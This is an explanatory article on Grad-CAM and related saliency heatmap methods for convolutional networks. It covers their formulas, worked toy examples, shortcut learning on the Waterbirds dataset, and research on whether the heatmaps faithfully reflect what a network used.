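# Grad-CAM and related saliency methods: what they show about CNN decisions, and whether explanations can guide training

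## Background: convolutional networks, heatmaps and the evidence behind a decision

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that takes in an image and outputs a number for each category it can recognise, such as "cat" or "bus". It learns from a large set of labelled examples rather than following hand-written rules. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. The trained network then gives an answer without a reason. Saliency methods try to supply part of the reason by assigning an importance to each part of the image and showing the result as a coloured heatmap over it. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, which draws a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.

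People use heatmaps to check whether a network bases its decisions on the evidence its designers intended. Some researchers also build heatmaps into training so that the network learns to rely on that evidence. Both uses depend on what a heatmap shows, which depends on how the network gets from pixels to an answer.

### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a colour image is three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window, the filter, across the image. At every position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the filter's weights, adds up the products over all channels and writes the sum into a new grid. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right produces a large number wherever a bright area borders a dark one to its right.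 A layer has many filters, and each produces one output channel, a grid of activations called a feature map.

In the notation of Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, lightly simplified, the activation at position $(i,j)$ of output channel $o$ is

$$A^{o}_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{h,w}\sum_{u}\theta_{h,w,u,o}\; f_{i+h,\,j+w,\,u}\Big),$$

where $f$ is the layer's input, $u$ runs over its channels, $h$ and $w$ run over the positions in the window, and $\theta$ holds the weights. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function $\max(z,0)$: it replaces negative sums with zero. Without a nonlinear step of this kind, a stack of convolutions would collapse into one linear operation.

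Each layer takes the previous layer's feature maps as input. At some layers the window moves two positions at a time, or a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, so the grids shrink and each number summarises a larger patch of the image. In Springenberg and colleagues' small networks, a 32 by 32 image ends up as 6 by 6 grids. Activations at this depth tend to respond to things like object parts, while early ones respond to edges. The top left of a late feature map still corresponds roughly to the top left of the image.

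Many CNNs then finish in two short steps. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, and a final layer takes a weighted sum of the means for each class:

$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z is the number of positions in the map, $w^c_k$ is its weight for class $c$, and $S_c$ is the class score. Suppose a toy network has only two feature maps, one that responds to webbed feet, with a mean activation of 0.5, and one that responds to tree bark, with a mean activation of 0.2. If their weights for "waterbird" are 4 and −1, the score is 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.8. Other CNNs, such as the VGG networks, end in fully connected layers, where every unit takes input from every position and the spatial layout is lost.

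A final function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Saliency methods mostly use the scores instead, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

The gradient of the score is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each input number. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes them all in one pass from the score back to the pixels, using the chain rule at each layer. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged where the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero elsewhere. Training uses the same procedure to compute the gradient of the loss, a measure of error on the labelled examples, with respect to the weights, and then shifts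 the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

### Shortcuts and the Waterbirds dataset

The usual loss depends only on whether the network predicts the right label, not on which pixels led to the prediction. A network can therefore do well by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task.

The standard controlled example is the Waterbirds dataset. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it, using birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on ocean or lake scenes and 95% of the landbirds on forest scenes. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of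 bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so researchers can measure accuracy separately for all four combinations of bird and background.

An ordinary ResNet-50, a common CNN, reached 97.3% average accuracy in their experiments, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average is weighted by how common each group is in the training data, so it approximates accuracy on a test set from the same source. Other training settings widened the gap. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, the average was 95.7% and the worst group fell to 21.3%. When the researchers stopped training early, the average was 93.8% and the worst group fell to 6.7%. Someone watching only the average would have seen a 3.5-point drop with early stopping, and missed that the network now misclassified nearly every picture in one group.

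A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of images from the training source and wrong on every exception. Held-out images from the same source don't reveal this, because they carry the same correlation. *AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version of the dataset, in which bird and background match in 100% of training images. A perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier then have identical accuracy on any sample from that source, however large. Researchers still use both versions. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports training runs with and without the exceptional groups.

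Sagawa and colleagues could see the failure because they had deliberately built it into the dataset and knew which images to count separately. With an ordinary dataset, someone first has to suspect that the network is relying on the background, then label the backgrounds. Making a heatmap takes only the network and one image, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Three readings of a heatmap

An attribution assigns a number to each part of an input for its share in the output. For a network with class score $S_c$ and an image of $N$ pixels, it is a list $R^c_1,\dots,R^c_N$, and the heatmap is that list drawn in colour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many lists would fit, because there are as many unknowns as features and only one prediction to account for. Each method chooses a list by adding its own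 requirement. People read the resulting heatmaps in at least three ways: as showing where the score is sensitive, where the score came from, or what would change the decision.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to distinguish how sensitive a prediction is to each input from how much each input contributes to it. A model predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The prediction is more sensitive to the second investment, where each extra dollar returns ten, but the first contributes 105,000 of the predicted 115,000 dollars. For images, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, phrase the sensitivity question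 as "what makes this image more/less a car?" and the contribution question as "what makes this image a car?"

The inputs that would change a decision are not always the ones that produced it, though the two are easy to confuse in a linear model like the one above. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the output is insensitive to $x$, yet the whole output came from $x$, since it would have been 0 at $x=0$. A two-input version is $f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs are 1, each deserves half the credit by symmetry. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both takes the output to zero. A network that recognises a gull equally well by its beak or by its feet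 would behave like this, and a heatmap that highlighted the beak would be a poor guide to the effect of covering it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. They studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, meaning the values that stand in for absent features, such as an all-black image. It is linear if, in a model with no interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. Two popular methods have both properties: integrated gradients, defined below, and SHAP, which builds on the Shapley value from game theory. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, they proved that no rule for reading such attributions can be guaranteed to beat random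 guessing on whether a small increase in a feature raises or lowers the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may therefore lower the score, and a feature with zero attribution may still matter. The proof concerns the worst model in the class, so a particular trained network may behave better, though they also found failures on average in experiments with eight datasets. To find out how specific changes to the input affect the output, they recommend making those changes and running the model many times. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had done a simple version of this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, where they covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed.

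A class's score alone does not determine the network's decision, because the network picks the class with the highest score. The prediction changes from "waterbird" to "landbird" only when the landbird score overtakes the waterbird score, so a patch that raises both equally has no effect on the choice. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) therefore separates maps that explain why the model predicted a class from maps that explain why it chose one class over another, and puts Grad-CAM in the first group.

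### Methods that work from the input gradient

Five methods compute an attribution at the level of single pixels, and all of them start from the gradient of the class score.

The **input gradient** of Simonyan and colleagues scores each pixel by the size of the derivative there, taking the largest of the three colour channels $u$:

$$M_{ij}=\max_{u}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij,u}}\right|.$$

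This is a pure sensitivity map, exact for tiny changes to the image and silent about large ones.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

The product of gradient and input is meant to show how much each pixel contributed to the score. Montavon and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside the layers), these values sum exactly to the score. The drawback is that a pixel with value zero always gets zero, so if black is coded as 0, the heatmap can't highlight a black ball on a white background.

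**Guided backpropagation**, from Springenberg and colleagues, alters the backward pass. At each ReLU it lets a signal through only if both the forward value $x^l$ and the signal $R^{l+1}$ arriving from above are positive:

$$R^{l}=\mathbf{1}[x^{l}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}.$$

The pictures are sharp, but they no longer show the gradient of anything the network computes. The method's inventors call the result "an imputed version" of the gradient.

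**SmoothGrad** averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}M_c(x+\epsilon_m),\qquad \epsilon_m\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed averaging gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, because raw maps look speckled and they found that a pixel's derivative can vary widely between two images no person could tell apart. Noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well for them, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement.

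**Integrated gradients** adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the real one:

$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The attributions sum to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. For the flat function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the integral gives the input its full attribution of 1, whereas the plain gradient and gradient times input both give 0. With a black baseline, however, black pixels still receive zero attribution because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero.

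### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. People easily confuse the two. A heatmap is plausible if it highlights the regions a viewer expects, and faithful if it highlights the regions the output depends on.

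Guided backpropagation can produce a map that is plausible but not faithful to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, until no learned weights were left. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed. A picture of a bird still produced a neat outline of the bird, even though the network could no longer recognise one. They also ran an edge detector, which uses no neural network, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

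In the opposite case, a network classifies Waterbirds images by background alone. A heatmap that highlighted the lake and not the gull would be faithful to the network, but most viewers would think the heatmap had missed the bird.

This makes judging heatmaps by eye risky. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that better reflect the network's real behaviour. For example, one of the two criteria used to evaluate SmoothGrad was visual coherence, meaning that the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. Anyone who applied that criterion to the background-sorting network would choose the wrong map. Smilkov and colleagues, who developed SmoothGrad, acknowledge that the speckle in raw gradients might accurately show scattered pixels that matter to the network.

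Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people or comparing the map with an outline of the object. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe how the network reached its output. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, where the same difficulty arises, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

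## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that end in global average pooling. In those networks the class score is a sum over image positions, so rearranging its formula gives a heatmap.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, swapped the order of the two sums in that formula:

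$$S_c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets, $M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$, is the CAM heatmap. Its value at each position is a weighted sum of the channels there, and the average of these values over all positions is the class score. The score therefore comes entirely from the positions, provided the final layer has no bias term. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and found that this made almost no difference to classification. They then enlarged the heatmap to the size of the image.

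The final weights differ from class to class, so the same feature maps produce a different heatmap for each class. In one photograph of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" covered the round upper part and the heatmap for "palace" covered the flat part below it.

But many networks don't have this structure. To use CAM on a VGG network, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the fully connected layers, add a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and train the result further on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The network's top prediction was then wrong for 33.4% of images, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, an older network, the error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, though two extra convolutional layers recovered most of the loss. The heatmap also explains the modified network, which may make its decisions differently from the original.

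### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need to rebuild the network by using gradients in place of the final-layer weights. The user picks a class $c$ and a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and runs the image through the network. Backpropagation from the class score to that layer then gives the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every channel and position. The average of these derivatives over all positions becomes the channel's weight:

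$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

To display the heatmap, software rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring cells, and overlays it on the image. The computation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

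Grad-CAM and CAM agree on any network that CAM can be applied to. In such a network, the score depends on each activation only through the average of its feature map, so $\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}=w^c_k/Z$ at every position. Averaging over positions therefore gives $\alpha^c_k=w^c_k/Z$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by $Z$, and rescaling for display removes that constant.

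The toy network with one channel for webbed feet and one for tree bark makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose its feature maps are now:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Their weights for "waterbird" are 1 and −1. The averages are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adding one to any entry of $A^1$ raises its average by a quarter and the score by 0.25, while adding one to any entry of $A^2$ lowers the score by 0.25. The channel weights are thus 0.25 and −0.25, and the map before the ReLU is

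$$0.25\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its entries sum to 0.5, the class score. The webbed feet at the top left contributed 1, and the bark at the bottom right contributed −0.5.

The entries of the map sum exactly to the score only because the network is so simple after the chosen layer. If fully connected layers follow, the derivative usually varies with the image and from position to position. Averaging over positions discards the differences between them, so the entries may no longer sum to the score. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weight a "partial linearization" of the later layers, meaning that it treats them as a simple weighted sum.

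Grad-CAM works for any output that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about photographs, and asked the model the colour of a red fire hydrant with a yellow cap. The heatmap for the answer "red" highlighted the lower part of the hydrant, and the heatmap for "yellow" highlighted the cap.

### What the ReLU and the rescaling discard

After the ReLU, the example's heatmap has a 1 at the top left and zeros everywhere else, so the bark's position looks the same as the two positions where neither channel responded. The entries now sum to 1, twice the class score. The bark channel can still affect the heatmap if it is active at the same position as the feet, because the ReLU is applied after the channels are added.

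Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only support for the class, and because negative regions probably belong to other objects. The ReLU also reduced the error rate for locating objects from 74.98% to 59.65% in a test with a single crop per image.

To see what counted against a class, a user can reverse the sign of the gradient:

$$\alpha^c_k=-\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

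The rest of the computation stays the same. In the example, the reversed map has 0.5 at the bottom right and zeros elsewhere, so it marks the bark. Setting the bark channel to zero would raise the waterbird score from 0.5 to 1. Selvaraju and colleagues call these maps counterfactual explanations, since removing what they highlight should raise the model's confidence in the class. That holds exactly in the toy network, but in a deeper one it is a prediction from the gradient, which can be confirmed only by removing the region and running the network again. If both maps are on the same scale, subtracting the reversed map from the ordinary one recovers the full map before the ReLU.

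Rescaling a heatmap for display removes the overall size of its values, so its brightest point is equally bright whether the class has very little support or a great deal. Comparing two rescaled heatmaps therefore can't show which class had more evidence.

### The choice of layer and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer. Earlier layers have finer grids but give worse maps, because they respond to edges that occur on both cats and dogs, and a single weight per channel can't separate the two animals. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a 200-layer ResNet, the heatmap changed little between most neighbouring layers but more at layers where the network shrinks its grids. When they computed it several of these reductions back from the output, it no longer picked out the right animal.

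The coarse grid of the last convolutional layer limits the heatmap's detail. In VGG-16, a 224 by 224 image becomes a set of 14 by 14 feature maps, so each cell stands for a square 16 pixels wide. Interpolation makes the enlarged heatmap look smooth without adding information. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the frames of bicycles were too thin to show up.

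Guided Grad-CAM adds finer detail. It enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation alone gives nearly the same picture whether the class is "cat" or "dog". The multiplication keeps only the detail inside the region for the chosen class, such as the stripes, ears and eyes for "tiger cat". In the original human studies, people found it easier to identify the class from the combined maps than from guided backpropagation alone.

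Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail, including the stripes, from guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues showed produces neat outlines even for a network with random weights. The stripes are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes. The coarse region depends on the class, but the lines inside it may come more from the edges in the photograph than from anything the network learned about cats.

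### Other ways to set the weights

Most of Grad-CAM's successors keep the weighted sum of feature maps but change the weights. In the table, $g^k_{ij}$ stands for the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, $x$ is the image, and $x_b$ is a baseline image.

| Method | Weight on channel $k$ | Cost of one heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}$ | One forward and one backward pass |
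| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum_{i,j}\beta^k_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$ | One forward and one backward pass |
| XGrad-CAM | $\sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\,g^k_{ij}$ | One forward and one backward pass |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$, separately at each position | One forward and one backward pass |
| Score-CAM | Softmax over channels of $S_c(x\circ H^k)-S_c(x_b)$ | One forward pass per channel |
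| Ablation-CAM | $(S_c-S_{c,k})/S_c$, where $S_{c,k}$ is the score with channel $k$ set to zero | One partial forward pass per channel |
| Eigen-CAM | Taken from the first principal component of the feature maps | One forward pass and a matrix decomposition |

Grad-CAM++ came out of a complaint about images with several objects of the same class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, imagined three feature maps of 80 positions each, active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, with a derivative of 1 wherever the map is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's average gives them weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the objects with a small footprint fade from the heatmap. Dividing by the number of active positions instead would give all three the same weight. To get a similar effect in real networks, they weighted each positive derivative by a coefficient, which in practice comes to

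$$\beta^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{2+g^k_{ij}\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}.$$

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, argue that this coefficient has very little effect. Its derivation starts from one equation per class with many unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would satisfy it. The derivation also treats the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. When Lerma and Lucas computed the values in VGG-16, the second term in the denominator was usually small compared with 2, so the coefficients were close to one half. For one sample image, most were between 0.48 and 0.53. A constant coefficient cancels out when the heatmap is rescaled, leaving Grad-CAM with the negative derivatives set to zero before averaging. In rare cases, the denominator comes close to zero and the coefficient becomes extremely large, positive or negative.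 Across 10,000 images, the extremes were about −1.4 million and 560,000.

They also tested whether the simpler method works as well as Grad-CAM++. They dimmed each image according to its heatmap, ran it through the network again and compared the probabilities of the correct class. On 4,219 images and a single network, the probability with Grad-CAM++ was on average 1.24 times that with Grad-CAM. With the simpler method, which keeps only positive gradients, it was 1.16 times. When they took gradients of the probabilities instead of the scores, the figures were 1.27 and 1.25. Most of the improvement therefore comes from dropping negative derivatives. Calling the simpler method "equivalent" to Grad-CAM++ is a little strong for the ordinary version that uses scores, because Grad-CAM++ kept a 6% advantage and the ratio between the two methods varied considerably from image to image.

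Dropping negative derivatives can hide evidence against a class. If the bark in the toy example were at the same position as the webbed feet, Grad-CAM would show 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 there. With only positive gradients, it would show 1, as if the bark had made no difference.

XGrad-CAM keeps the negative derivatives but uses a weighted average, giving more weight to derivatives at positions where the channel is active. If a channel is active at only one position, XGrad-CAM uses the derivative there, while Grad-CAM also averages in the derivatives from inactive positions. XGrad-CAM is designed so that the map sums to the class score, as CAM's does. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the map before the final ReLU sums exactly to the score, for the same reason that gradient times input does. The derivatives in the toy network are constant, so XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM give identical weights there.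 *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, still lists Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM among the methods in its field.

According to *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), LayerCAM multiplies each activation by the positive part of its own derivative, instead of by an averaged derivative, and then sums over channels, which gives finer and better localised maps. HiResCAM does the same but keeps the negative derivatives.

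The remaining methods avoid gradients. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that compares three feature maps. The map for an animal's head had the highest Grad-CAM weight, but an image showing only the region it highlights raised the class score the least. Score-CAM measures each map's effect on the class score directly. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 (the mask $H^k$ in the table), multiplies the image by it and records the class score. A softmax over the channels turns the results into weights. These are always positive, so no channel can count against the class, and if the feature maps are never negative, the final ReLU changes nothing.

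*Score-CAM* tested heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet images by keeping only the half of the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and measuring how far the class probability fell. The average drop was 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. Score-CAM has an advantage on this test that may not carry over to others, because it chooses its weights by masking the image with feature maps, and the test masks the image with a heatmap. Score-CAM is also slow. VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, and *Cluster-CAM* (2023) reports that gradient-free methods need hundreds or even thousands of forward passes.

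Ablation-CAM sets one channel at a time to zero and records the drop in the score as a fraction of the original score. It needs less computation than Score-CAM because it reruns only the layers after the chosen one. In the toy network, removing the webbed-feet channel takes the score from 0.5 to −0.5, for a weight of 2, and removing the bark channel takes it to 1, for a weight of −1. Grad-CAM's two weights were equal in size. Ablation-CAM's differ because the drop in score already depends on how active the channel was. The method then multiplies by the activation again, so activation counts twice, and the map doesn't add up to the score even in the one architecture where CAM's does. Other variants, including ShapleyCAM, base the weights on Shapley values.

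*Eigen-CAM* (2020) uses neither gradients nor the class score. It finds the combination of channels that accounts for most of the variation in the feature maps and displays it as the heatmap. The heatmap is therefore the same for every class, and *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) notes that it does not reflect the contribution to the prediction. *Eigen-CAM* describes the method as robust to classification errors made by the fully connected layers. This is useful for finding objects, but someone trying to understand a classification error needs a heatmap that depends on that error.

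Many current image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps in their later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mixes information between tokens. To apply Grad-CAM, software arranges the patch tokens from a late layer in their original grid and treats each token coordinate as a channel, so the formulas stay the same. If the model predicts the class from a separate summary token, the patch tokens after the last mixing step don't affect the score and have zero gradient, so the user has to choose an earlier layer. The maps are also harder to interpret than a CNN's. Token values can be negative, so a negative weight times a negative value shows up as support, and by the late layers a token may hold information from anywhere in the image.

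### Finding the object and explaining the decision

Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM partly by how well it located objects. The 2015 ImageNet localisation challenge requires a method to name the object in an image and draw a box around it. To produce the box, the researchers kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. VGG-16 was trained only on category labels, not boxes.

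With one guess per image, Grad-CAM's localization error was 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM on the modified VGG network. With five guesses, CAM did better, at 45.14% against 46.41%. A box counts as correct only if the category is also right, and the unmodified network used by Grad-CAM was the better classifier, with 30.38% of its first guesses wrong against 33.40% for the modified one. Among images whose category the network named correctly on the first guess, Grad-CAM got the box right about 62% of the time and CAM about 64%. Grad-CAM's boxes were slightly worse, and its lead on the first guess came from leaving the classifier intact.

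Selvaraju and colleagues also ran a version of the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of the heatmap falls on an object of the right class. The original game uses only classes present in the image. They made heatmaps for the network's top five predictions, some of them wrong, and let a method reject a class if its heatmap stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for contrastive marginal winning probability (c-MWP), an earlier method that passes a signal back through the network from the output.

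These were good results for 2016, but they measure whether the heatmap lands on the object. If a classifier relies on the background, a faithful heatmap would count as a miss in the pointing game. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that localisation error does not necessarily reflect what drove the decision, yet they criticise Grad-CAM partly because its maps often cover only part of an object. CAM's maps for "hen" highlighted mainly the head. If the network recognises hens by their heads, a map of the whole bird would give a more accurate bounding box but a less accurate explanation of the decision.

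One test in the original Grad-CAM paper shows that a heatmap can score better on localisation while getting worse at telling classes apart. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced every derivative with its absolute value, which made evidence against a class indistinguishable from evidence for it, but the localisation error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. They explain that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map that can't distinguish between classes.

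In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and both animals a probability of practically zero. Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the dog and the cat. The researchers present this as robustness, which it is for locating animals. But the cat heatmap doesn't show that the network considered a cat extremely unlikely. It shows which late features raise the cat score, however little that score mattered to the outcome.

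A heatmap can also highlight an object that could not have affected the network's output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network whose output could not depend on the bottom strip of the image, and Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of that strip. Grad-CAM applies one weight to a whole feature map, so a feature map that matters at the top of the image also adds to the heatmap wherever else it is active.

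## Whether Grad-CAM marks the places the network used

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which causes no error in a network that ends in global average pooling. Many other networks flatten their feature maps into one long list and give every entry its own weight, so webbed feet at the top of the image can count for more than webbed feet at the bottom.

### The flaw in averaging

Take a network whose last convolutional layer has one feature map, $A$, followed by a fully connected layer with one weight per position, $W$, and no bias:

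$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score is 1 × 4 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 4, and all of it comes from the top left cell. The bottom right cell is just as active, but its weight is zero, so the score would be 4 whatever its activation. The derivatives of the score are the four weights. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5 and produces

$$0.5\,A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

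Both cells are equally bright in this heatmap. Checking the total wouldn't expose the mistake, because the entries happen to sum to 4, the correct score. XGrad-CAM, which averages the derivatives weighted by the activations, also produces 0.5 and therefore the same map.

Grad-CAM can even highlight a cell that lowers the class score. If the bottom right weight were −1, that cell would cancel the top left one and the score would be 0. The average weight would still be positive, at 0.25, so Grad-CAM would show both cells as support for the class.

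In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) trace the problem to Grad-CAM's use of a single number to weight each feature map. That number can scale the whole map or flip its sign, but it can't weaken one part relative to another.

A recent result puts a bound on the loss. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, arrange the derivatives in a matrix $G$ with one row per position and one column per channel. Grad-CAM in effect replaces $G$ with a matrix $W$ in which every column is flat. When the activations change slightly, by $\Delta A$, the error in the predicted change of the score is at most

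$$\|G-W\|\,\|\Delta A\|.$$

Grad-CAM's bound is provably never smaller than the one obtained by estimating the best single spatial pattern from the derivatives. The two bounds are equal only when the best pattern is flat, as it is when the layer feeds directly into global average pooling. On real images, the best single pattern captured only 30 to 35% of the gradient's squared size, so a flat pattern could not have captured more.

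### HiResCAM and its guarantee

Draelos and Carin's remedy, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own derivative instead of an average, and then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

In the example, this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The map now marks only the cell that produced the score.

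The proof that this always works for networks ending in one fully connected layer is short. The class score of such a network is

$$S_c=b_c+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij},$$

where $b_c$ is the bias and $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the weight for channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. The derivative with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is simply $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so

$$H^c_{ij}=\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}.$$

The map's entries are the same terms that the network adds to the bias $b_c$ to get the score $S_c$, so they sum to $S_c-b_c$. Each entry is the amount the score would drop if all the activations at that position were zero.

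The guarantee holds only when the heatmap comes from the last convolutional layer and explains the raw score, with a single fully connected layer in between. It still holds if global average pooling comes before the fully connected layer, and HiResCAM then gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM after rescaling. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have this structure, so the averaging flaw doesn't affect heatmaps from their last convolutional layer.

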